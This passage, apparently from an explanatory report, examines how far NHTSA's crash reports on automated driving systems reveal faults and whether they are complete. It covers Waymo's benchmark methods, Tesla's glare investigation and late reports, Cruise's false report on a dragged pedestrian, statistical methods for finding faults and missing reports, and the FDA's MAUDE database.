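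Waymo compares outcomes that appear in both sets of data, such as injuries and airbag deployments, rather than judging which minor crashes people would report. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

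Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city, because busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Partly as a result, its benchmarks are far higher than those in the IIHS study. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area. Waymo's method is better suited to a fleet that works mainly in the city centre, but the gap shows how much a benchmark depends on the choice of area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures for the earlier period give 76%.

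Waymo's crash rate excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police data used for comparison don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but if a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash won't appear in Waymo's rate. Waymo also excludes crashes in which another vehicle hit one of its legally parked cars.

Results for single cities also need caution. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, where it has had none. At the human rate of 0.17 per million miles, its 21.1 million miles would have produced between three and four such crashes on average, with about a 3% chance of none. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

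Waymo has an interest in these results, and Lin and colleagues note that the company with the best data on exposure is often the one being evaluated. Publishing the report numbers lets outsiders check Waymo's crash counts against the federal file, but there is no equivalent federal record of its miles. The IIHS study also had to use Waymo's mileage figures, so it provides an independent assessment of the crashes but not of the miles driven.

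### Comparing the mix of crashes

An analyst without mileage data can still compare the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did this for every company that reported ADS crashes. He matched 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones, using a language model to classify the narratives. To make the two sets comparable, he tried several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the differences that appeared under all of them.

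Two differences remained. In the main analysis of driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. These results don't show that automated cars crash less often, because a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

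Jang also estimated exposure for rear-end crashes. If a car's chance of being hit from behind depends mainly on how much it drives, the number of times it is hit from behind can stand in for mileage. Driverless cars ran into the car in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the ratio is one to one. Teoh and colleagues' counts for Waymo are similar, with two crashes into the car in front and 13 hits from behind. But a system that brakes sharply for no reason will be hit more often, which would make its ratio look better.

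The paper also identifies problems with comparing crash severity. In the full set of ADS reports, 791 crashes led to a tow for the automated car alone, while only 159 led to a tow for the other vehicle. Companies tow cars that can't resume automated driving, even after minor damage, so a tow doesn't indicate the same severity for a robotaxi as for a private car.

Empty cars also distort injury comparisons. About half of the driverless cars had nobody inside, and Jang found that this accounted for around 42% of the apparent gap in the share of crashes with an injury. Airbag deployments are a better measure, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are both 82%, so empty cars probably explain little of its advantage over human drivers.

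## What would it take to find a systematic failure in the reports?

A fleet's crash rate doesn't show whether it has a systematic failure. Suppose a robotaxi fleet in Dallas has five crashes per million miles, from late braking, bad turns and other drivers' mistakes. A fleet in Denver has one per million miles, nearly always when its cars are driving towards a low sun. The Denver cars crash less often but have a recurring fault, which one software update might fix. An analyst needs mileage to compare the two rates, but finding the Denver fault requires enough detail about each crash to see that the crashes are alike.

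### The details that reveal a recurring fault

The menu entries on NHTSA's form are too coarse to identify most faults. If glare blinds a car's cameras and it drives into a stopped lorry, the form will record a car proceeding straight and contact at its front. The entries will be the same if the driver floored the accelerator. The narrative can distinguish these crashes, but only if companies describe them in similar detail. If one company mentions the glare and another writes only that its car touched a lorry, the more candid company will seem to have more crashes caused by glare.

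The weather columns are a poor substitute, because a car facing a low sun is usually driving in clear weather. They also don't match what NHTSA looks for. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency limits "reduced visibility" to conditions the car can't clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Ordinary rain and darkness don't normally count, because wipers and headlights deal with them. An analyst who searched the file for rain and darkness would collect many irrelevant crashes and could miss crashes in glare.

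The system version can show whether a fault appeared in one release and disappeared in a later one. The ODD field helps to separate failures in conditions the makers designed the system for from crashes in conditions where the car shouldn't have let the driver use it. Tesla withholds the narrative, the version and the ODD field in nearly all its Level 2 reports, and a court has let NHTSA keep the narrative and the version secret.

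### Testing whether one version stands out

An analyst who has these fields can look for a fault without knowing the mileage. Using disproportionality analysis, a method drug regulators use to search reports of side effects, the analyst checks whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. For driving systems, the product can be a software version. The following numbers are invented.

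| | Poor-visibility crashes | Other crashes | All reports | Poor-visibility share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Version B | 15 | 285 | 300 | 5% |
| Both | 35 | 365 | 400 | 8.75% |

The usual measure is the odds ratio. Version A has 20 poor-visibility crashes for every 80 others, so its odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Version B's odds are 15/285, or about 0.053. Dividing A's odds by B's gives an odds ratio of 4.75. If both versions had the same mix of crashes, the ratio would be 1.

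Chance could produce some difference, so the analyst also needs a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. The natural logarithm of 4.75 is 1.56, and its standard error is the square root of 1/20 + 1/80 + 1/15 + 1/285, or about 0.36. The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts the results back to ratios, to get an interval of about 2.3 to 9.7. The whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

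If the company withholds the version, the analyst has only the bottom row, which shows 35 poor-visibility crashes in 400 reports. Two versions with the same share of these crashes could produce that total, with about nine in A's reports and 26 in B's. Withholding the narratives can hinder the analysis just as much, because the analyst then knows that A has 100 reports and B has 300 but can't tell which crashes involved poor visibility.

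Wrong version numbers also weaken the test. If a fifth of each version's reports were labelled with the other version, the odds ratio would fall from 4.75 to about 2.4, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.8.

The number of reports matters too. With a fifth as many reports in the same proportions, A would have 4 poor-visibility crashes in 20 reports and B would have 3 in 60. The ratio would still be 4.75, but the interval would run from just under 1 to about 23. An analyst couldn't rule out chance, even if the fault were real.

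### Why a high odds ratio isn't proof

An odds ratio compares shares of reports, so a version can have a high ratio because it has fewer crashes of other kinds. If version A has driven 40 million miles and version B has driven 20 million, A has 0.5 poor-visibility crashes per million miles and B has 0.75. A is safer in poor visibility, even though its odds ratio is 4.75. The ratio is high only because A has had far fewer other crashes than B.

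The versions may also have driven in different conditions. If A was in use from November to February and B from May to August, A probably drove in more fog and low sun. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing crashes from the same months and states, but each comparison then uses fewer reports. The public file gives both the month and the state. Better telemetry can also distort the result if it helps a company notice some kinds of crash more than others.

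Searching widely for differences creates false alarms. An analyst who tests 20 kinds of failure in each of ten versions makes 200 comparisons. Even if no version had a fault, about five of the 95% intervals would lie wholly above 1 by chance. The analyst can treat each result as a lead and check whether it appears again in later reports.

The method can also miss a fault, because if every version handles glare equally badly, none will stand out. The analyst would then have to compare the company with its competitors, but their cars may drive on different roads and their narratives may contain more detail. Tesla's redactions make this comparison especially hard for Level 2 systems.

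### What pattern-mining has found

Academic researchers have mostly used broader methods to look for features that often occur together. In their December 2025 study, Palit and colleagues first used K-means clustering to sort 2,380 records from the Order into four groups. This method treats each record as a point and divides the points into a chosen number of groups, so that each point lies close to the centre of its own group.

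Three of the clusters were mainly Level 2 crashes, mostly involving Teslas travelling straight ahead on fast roads. The fourth was mainly ADS crashes on slower city streets, 47% of them at junctions. The clusters therefore largely reflect what was already known, that Tesla owners use driver assistance on motorways and robotaxis work in cities.

The groups are also hard to interpret because of how the researchers prepared the data. K-means needs numbers, so they replaced each category with a number. If Ford were 4, Honda 5 and Tesla 12, the program would treat Ford as much closer to Honda than to Tesla, although the numbers are only labels. A different numbering could produce different groups.

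They then searched each group for association rules, which take the form "if a report has feature X, it usually has feature Y". Each rule has three scores:

- **Support** is the share of all records that have both features.
- **Confidence** is the share of records with X that also have Y.
- **Lift** is the confidence divided by Y's share of all records. A lift of 2 means that Y is twice as common in records with X as it is overall.

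Lift, like the odds ratio, shows whether two things appear together more often than expected. The search produced 9,165 rules, and for each of the four groups the study lists the ten with the highest lift, or close to it. The strongest of these 40 is that if the robotaxi company Zoox reported a crash on a dry road, the car was a Toyota. Its confidence is 100% and its lift is 13.26, which implies that Toyotas made up about 7.5% of the group. The rule describes which cars Zoox used for its tests and contains no information about how they drove.

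Many other rules are true of almost any traffic. When a Tesla crashed in cloudy and rainy weather, the road was wet 99% of the time. When the front of the other vehicle was damaged, the damage to the automated car was often at its rear. Waymo, which files many of the ADS reports, uses Jaguars, so a related rule from which the researchers infer that automated Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions may only reflect which car other drivers had the most chances to hit. In the ADS group, 40% of cars had stopped before the crash. The researchers suggest that these cars might have had trouble recognising their surroundings, but many could have been waiting at a red light.

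A more promising rule is that, in one Level 2 group, 81% of the crashes that damaged the whole front of the car on a wet road were collisions with a fixed object. This might mean the software drives too fast for wet roads, but human drivers also skid into barriers in the rain, and the researchers think the drivers may be to blame. An analyst could test the software explanation by checking whether some versions have a larger share of these crashes than others, but none of the 40 rules includes a software version.

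Palit and colleagues also describe earlier work on the Order's data. Ding and colleagues modelled injury severity in 1,001 Level 2 and 548 ADS crashes, and Yan and colleagues grouped 1,374 crashes by shared features. Injury severity is useful for deciding which crashes matter most, but it depends heavily on speed and on who was hit, so it is weak evidence of what the system did wrong.

Alambeigi and colleagues came closer to identifying a fault with much less data. They applied topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, to the narratives of 114 crashes reported in California. The most common scenarios included rear-end collisions at junctions and crashes in which the driver had taken over from the system. Engineers can investigate a specific pattern like crashes during handovers. The researchers found it in the kind of text that Tesla withholds from the federal file.

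### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA has found a probable systematic failure in Tesla's reports, starting from only four of them. On 17 October 2024, its Office of Defects Investigation opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering about 2.4 million vehicles. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the Tesla in each of the four crashes had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, and one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

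The Order was essential to this case. NHTSA listed the four reports as the reason for the investigation, and its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024), which would list any consumer complaints behind it, has no entries. Four similar crashes, one of them fatal, were enough to justify asking Tesla for more information, so the agency didn't need a statistical test. An outside analyst would have had to pick the same four out from Tesla's other reports without the narratives, and could then only have published a suspicion.

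On 5 November NHTSA sent Tesla seven detailed requests in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The requests show how much evidence was missing from the public file.

| What an investigator needs to know | Public file on a Tesla crash | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|---|
| Which software was running? | Withheld | FSD version and firmware |
| Did the car warn the driver? | No column | Number and type of visibility alerts, and the time between the last one and the crash |
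| How fast was the car going? | Speed before the crash | Speed at impact |
| What did the car record? | Whether video or crash-recorder data exist | The video, recorder data and vehicle logs |
| How much did people use the system? | The crashed car's odometer reading | Monthly mileage in each driving mode |
| Had Tesla changed the system? | No column | Every relevant change, its date and the reason for it |

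By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. Seven had report numbers under the Order, and the agency named the manufacturer as its source for the other two. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA explains that Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In these crashes, FSD either didn't detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver too late. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

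These answers let NHTSA describe the suspected fault more precisely. In 2024 it was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 it was focusing on the "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. Tesla developed this system when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system alerted the driver only immediately before impact or not at all.

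Version data also mattered. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to the detection system. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. It probably wouldn't have changed the other six, so NHTSA had reason to doubt that the update was a complete fix. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had received it.

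NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, a required step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more reports under the Order that may be related. It has published the report numbers for these six and for the seven it had already counted, so outsiders can look up all 13 rows in the public file. They can use those rows to search for matching news stories or similar crashes, but they still can't compare the software versions.

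In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA made 24 requests. It asked for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company knew about the limits of using only cameras. It also asked why Tesla changed a visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, how often the detection software missed poor visibility, and how often it raised a false alarm. Those error rates could reveal a fault even in drives that didn't end in a crash, which no analysis of crash reports can do.

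Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash and the radar documents (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, more than two years after the case opened, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a decision to close it.

The agency also requests data on smaller batches of reported crashes, as it did for 22 crashes on 2 December 2025. Tesla asked the agency to keep its answers confidential, arguing that they would reveal how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents. An outsider would need those details to tell a software fault from a driver's mistake.

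Even a genuine recurring fault may not lead to a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). An outside analyst could correctly identify a fault and still disagree with the regulator about whether it was dangerous enough to require a remedy.

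### A Waymo fault that caused no crashes

Crash reports can't reveal a fault before it causes a crash. In 2025 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, sometimes while children were getting on or off. The company's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so Waymo had nothing to report about these incidents under the Order.

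Waymo may have been the first to notice the problem. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* begins on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo identified the incident through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to "a media report" (NHTSA, quoted in Michigan Public, 2025).

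School bus cameras in Austin then showed that the problem was widespread, having recorded at least 19 violations since August. Good Morning America says this footage prompted NHTSA's investigation, but the agency gives a different explanation. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the school district reviewed its footage after an earlier incident. Most likely, then, a news story alerted NHTSA and the bus footage later provided evidence of a pattern. Neither the Order's reports nor consumer complaints appear to have revealed the fault first.

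According to the NTSB, Waymo notified NHTSA on 10 December that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin from January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked (see also Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software.

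The Order is better suited to detecting another Waymo fault, in which cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. These were collisions with property, so they could trigger reports. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* records that the agency opened an investigation in May 2024, citing incident reports, and that none of the collisions caused an injury. If a fault causes minor collisions, reports of them can therefore expose it before anyone is hurt.

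Both recalls also show why a version number has to identify a particular release. Waymo's school-bus recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November 2025. The barrier recall covers all software released before 7 November 2024. All of this is "5th Generation" software, so Waymo's version entry, "5th Gen", is the same for a car with either fault as for a repaired one. To check whether barrier collisions stopped after the fix, an outsider would have to use the date of each crash as a substitute for the version, which works only if Waymo updated its whole fleet at about the same time.

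## How can anyone tell whether the reports are complete and true?

A search for recurring faults works only if companies have reported the relevant crashes and described them correctly. A company may never detect a crash, detect it but not report it, report it late, or report it falsely.

| Failure | Does it break the Order? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The company never detects the crash | No | Police records, news stories, complaints |
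| It detects the crash but doesn't report it | Yes | The same sources, and the company's internal records |
| It reports the crash late | Yes | The dates of the crash, the notice and the report |
| It reports the crash falsely | Yes | Video, vehicle logs, witnesses |

Outsiders can't tell a crash that a company never detected from one it chose not to report, because neither appears in the public file. Only choosing not to report violates the Order, since the duty to report begins when a company has notice of the crash. Late and false reports leave more evidence than missing ones. Tesla filed many reports months after the crashes, and the robotaxi company Cruise omitted from a report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

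### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ25002) into Tesla's crash reports. An audit query is NHTSA's standard review of whether a company is meeting its legal duties, and this one covers about 2.6 million vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), lists 123 reports that Tesla filed long after the crashes, often several months or more. At the time, companies had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them.

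Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem. The agency wanted to find out whether that was true, whether other crashes were still unreported, and whether the late reports contained all the required data.

A long gap between a crash and its report doesn't prove a violation, because the deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. Suppose a car sends Tesla crash data on 1 March, a faulty database search fails to find the data until 1 August, and Tesla files a report on 2 August. The report was on time if notice began in August, but five months late if it began in March. The Order's definition of notice supports the March date, since it covers information a company has received in any form, including from vehicles. But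 if the car's modem had failed and sent nothing, Tesla would have had no notice in March, and the same gap would be lawful.

NHTSA first sent its questions on 25 September 2025, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). It replaced them on 10 October with a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which asked:

- when Tesla first had notice of each listed crash, and why the report came so much later;
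- what Tesla meant by sources of notice such as "Internal Data Process Review" and "Data Privacy Request";
- how Tesla searches for reportable crashes, and how it has changed that process since August 2021;
- which system outages or faulty communication modules in cars might have interrupted reporting;
- whether Tesla had finished searching "older data" that its tools had missed, and whether any other source was incomplete.

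NHTSA also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which officials had read about in *The Independent*. According to the newspaper's headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. The question shows that officials compare news stories with the reports companies submit, although the crash may not have been reportable.

NHTSA's October revision dropped the request that would have measured missing reports most directly. In September, NHTSA said it had information about crashes in consumer claims that Tesla might not have reported. It told Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that had come from such claims and was missing from the file. The revision asked only how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, including those that its telemetry doesn't support. The September letter also excluded cases where the crash had broken the car's communications, some of which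 could be among the most violent.

Tesla filed its first response on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla said the material would reveal how it identifies incidents and assesses its own data sources. An outside analyst would need this information to judge how many crashes are missing.

According to Electrek (2026), the audit was still active on 12 January 2026, when Tesla complained that answering several NHTSA investigations at once, including this one, was "unduly burdensome". NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since then.

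In March 2026, as part of its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, NHTSA wrote that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from consistently identifying crashes with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. One of the seven reports counted in that investigation is also on the audit's list of late reports, and Tesla took almost seven months to report the investigation's fatal crash. NHTSA may therefore have been investigating a probable fault without records of some relevant crashes.

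An outsider could have noticed many of these delays, because the public file gives the months of the crash, the notice and the report. But Tesla itself supplies the month of notice, so an outsider can't tell whether the delay happened before or after the company had the information.

### Cruise's false report

The Cruise crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The sequence below comes from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement with Cruise, and from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The entry for 13 October comes from the California DMV's suspension order (2023).

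| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October | A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car didn't detect her underneath it, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. |
| 3 October, morning | Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video, but the part that showed the dragging didn't play. |
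| 3 October, later | Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video, then filed its one-day report. The narrative left out the dragging. |
| 11 October | Cruise filed its ten-day report, which left it out again. |
| 13 October | The California DMV received the full video. |
| 3 November | Cruise filed an updated report that described the dragging. |

The full story came out because the car's cameras had recorded the crash and two regulators talked to each other. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it footage ending at the car's first stop. It said it learned of the rest from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson told the news site CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

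Cruise later disclosed that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before its meetings with officials on 3 October. It said staff had meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. This may explain why nobody mentioned the dragging on the call, but not why the written report left it out, since the form was supposed to include a description of what happened before, during and after the crash.

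The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report didn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's finding and deserves more weight, because Cruise made it against its own interests.

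Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement also requires a safety compliance programme and annual reports, and prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks its terms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the employees whom Cruise identified as responsible no longer work at the company.

Cruise reached its civil settlement with NHTSA first, on 26 September 2024, with a penalty of $1.5 million. It also reviewed all its earlier reports under the Order and added "necessary details" about the driving system or the incident to four of them. Those four reports covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so incomplete accounts weren't limited to the crash that made the news.

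For at least two years, Cruise also had to send NHTSA data that outside analysts have wanted from every company. Every 90 days it had to report how many vehicles it ran and how many miles they drove in each postcode, with or without a safety driver. It also had to report software updates and known traffic violations. The settlement doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

### Penalties and other checks

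Cruise left its one-day report uncorrected for 31 days and its ten-day report for 23. At the 2025 maximum of $27,874 a day, the penalty for those 54 days would be about $1.51 million. This is close to what Cruise paid, though the settlement contains no explanation of the sum and also released the company from civil penalties over all its earlier reports under the Order.

Tesla could in theory owe far more. If each of the 123 reports were 90 days late, the daily penalties would total about $309 million, although the law caps penalties for a related series of violations at less than half of that. The penalties are therefore potentially much heavier for long delays across many reports than for one false account that a company corrects within a month, but they won't deter either if the company expects nobody to notice.

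NHTSA says it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check that companies are reporting what they should. These sources can also reveal problems that reports under the Order don't capture. When NHTSA investigated whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws, it had 62 complaints and four media reports, but only 14 reports under the Order. The difference doesn't show how many crash reports are missing, because a driver can complain that the car ran a red light even if it didn't hit anything.

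The agency can also demand the evidence behind a report, which can show whether the system was involved. In its earlier Autopilot investigation, NHTSA analysed 956 Tesla crashes from several sources. It set aside 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or the system wasn't fully engaged, and another 131 because the evidence was inconclusive.

Answering such demands takes a lot of time. In the traffic-law investigation, Tesla told NHTSA in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day. For some of the more detailed questions, it expected to process ten incidents a week. At that pace, answering those questions for all 1,043 crashes that Electrek counted for 2025 would take two years.

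The public may also never see the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists.

### NHTSA's case against independent verification

Some commenters on the Order's renewal in 2026 wanted independent or additional verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that this wasn't necessary "at this time". It considered some of the proposals, such as cryptographic audit ledgers, to be vehicle design standards, which fall outside a reporting scheme. It also argued that verification would add to companies' work and delay reports that it wants while evidence is fresh. NHTSA said it already uses other sources and does its own investigations.

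Delay is a good reason not to make companies verify a crash before they report it, but a weak reason not to check the report afterwards. NHTSA already had the full video when Cruise filed its false report. Comparing the two wouldn't have delayed the filing, and could have led to a correction weeks before 3 November. Tesla's reports arrived months after the crashes even though no verification step delayed them.

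The burden on companies depends on how many reports an auditor checks. NHTSA expects companies to make 9,574 filings a year. If an auditor checked a random 1% of them and each check took the company ten hours, the extra work would be about 960 hours, or 5% of the time NHTSA estimates for the whole scheme. Ten hours is only a guess, but even if each check took twenty, the increase would be 10%.

The two cases give some support to NHTSA's argument about other sources. The agency noticed Tesla's delays by reviewing the reports, and learned of a possible omission from a newspaper. But news stories are a poor check on less serious crashes. In the Cruise case, the decisive source was a video from the company itself, which NHTSA received after a serious crash led to a meeting the next morning. A low-speed crash is unlikely to get as much attention. Cruise corrected its four other reports only after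 reviewing its past filings, so NHTSA's usual sources may not have been enough to reveal the errors.

### Estimating missing reports from two lists

Anyone with two incomplete lists of crashes can estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes in a city, police records contain 50, and 40 appear in both. The company reported 80% of the crashes in the police records. If it reported the same share of all crashes, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 90 different crashes, so about 10 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that crashes in one list are no more or less likely than others to appear in the other.

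| | In police records | Not in police records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reported | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Company didn't report | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 (estimated) |
| Total | 50 | 50 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The company reported 80 crashes, including 40 of the 50 that police recorded, or 80%. If it also reported 80% of the crashes that police didn't record, the estimated total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The two lists together contain 90 different crashes, so about ten are on neither. Because the numbers are so small, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 90 to 109.

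The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that police are just as likely to record a crash whether or not the company reported it. This is often untrue, because a violent crash is more likely both to trigger a car's telemetry and to bring the police. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. In the next example, the true number of crashes is 200.

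| Type of crash | True total | Company reports | Police record | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Minor | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| All crashes together | 200 | 100 | 90 | 66 | 136 |

A single estimate from all the crashes misses 64 of them. Estimating severe and minor crashes separately gives the right answer, because the lists are independent within each group. Real data are harder to divide this cleanly, and an estimate based on only two shared crashes would be very uncertain.

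The lists also overlap too much if the company learns of crashes from the police. An analyst can reduce this problem by using only the reports where the company names telemetry as its source. But if some drivers tell the police and others tell the manufacturer, and few tell both, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

Matching errors can distort the result just as much. If the analyst recognises only 32 of the 40 shared crashes in the first example, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. The fields Lambert uses to match Tesla's reports with news stories would help, but some matches in a large city would remain uncertain.

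Both lists must also cover the same kind of crash. If driver assistance was off in five of the 50 police cases, only 45 belong in the calculation and the estimate falls to 90. Police often don't know whether a Tesla's system was engaged, which makes the method hard to use for Level 2 cars. It suits driverless taxis better, because an analyst knows that no human driver was in control. The analyst would still have to exclude police cases that meet none of the Order's reporting triggers.

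Comparing a robotaxi company's reports with the crash reports it files in California won't reveal crashes it never detected, because those would be missing from both. The comparison is more useful for checking whether the company gives two regulators the same account. Police records are better for estimating how many crashes are missing, since the company doesn't write them. Even then, a match shows only that the company reported the crash, not that its report was accurate, so the crash that Cruise misreported in October 2023 would have counted as a match.

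## How do other mandatory databases give outsiders access?

Regulators of medical devices, online platforms and aircraft also rely on companies' reports, but their rules on what outsiders may see differ from NHTSA's. The US medical device database includes companies' narratives, which Tesla withholds from its crash reports. The European Union publishes online platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content, and has begun to let researchers apply for the platforms' internal data. US aviation authorities keep much of their raw safety data confidential but publish thorough investigations of accidents.

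### Medical devices: readable narratives, no exposure

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Since 1999 it has published them in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report an event after learning of it. It must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would probably cause death or serious injury next time. MAUDE therefore includes some near misses, which the Order leaves out.

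Each report can include the device's brand, model and lot number, codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient, and narratives of the event and of the manufacturer's own evaluation. FDA deletes business secrets and personal data but leaves the surrounding text. It marks a deleted business secret with "(b)(4)" and a deleted personal detail with "(b)(6)", according to *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. A reader may therefore see that a product's composition is missing from an otherwise complete account. FDA also hides the names of the hospital and the person who reported, which makes it harder to match a report with a news story or a lawsuit.

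Counting rows is as unreliable in MAUDE as in the crash file. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report one event, the downloadable files contain four records of it. A single record can also summarise hundreds of events. An analyst who counts rows may therefore overcount some problems and undercount others.

MAUDE has no figures for how often people use each device, and FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates or compare devices. Sales figures don't fully solve this problem, because people may report the same event more often for one product than for another. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* discusses two types of implanted defibrillator, one placed under the skin and one connected to the heart through a vein. Dividing MAUDE reports of unnecessary shocks by the number of devices distributed gives 3.5% for the first type and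 0.2% for the second. Trials and large registries have found comparable rates for the two, so the gap probably arises because doctors more often report a problem they are unsure how to manage.

### The reports FDA kept out of public view

MAUDE used to omit a large share of the reports that FDA received. From 1997 to 2019, FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting Program let some manufacturers send periodic spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions instead of individual reports, and those spreadsheets didn't go into MAUDE.

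The programme had a reasonable purpose. A former official told KFF Health News in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that about 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Spreadsheets let reviewers look for new problems and sudden increases. FDA later said it hadn't published the spreadsheets because their format didn't fit MAUDE. That is a weak reason for secrecy, since the agency now offers them as separate files on its website.

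Anyone who relied on MAUDE, the public database, would have badly underestimated the problems with surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database. After a stapler locked during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Even Robert Califf, who had led FDA until 2017, had never heard of the programme behind the hidden database.

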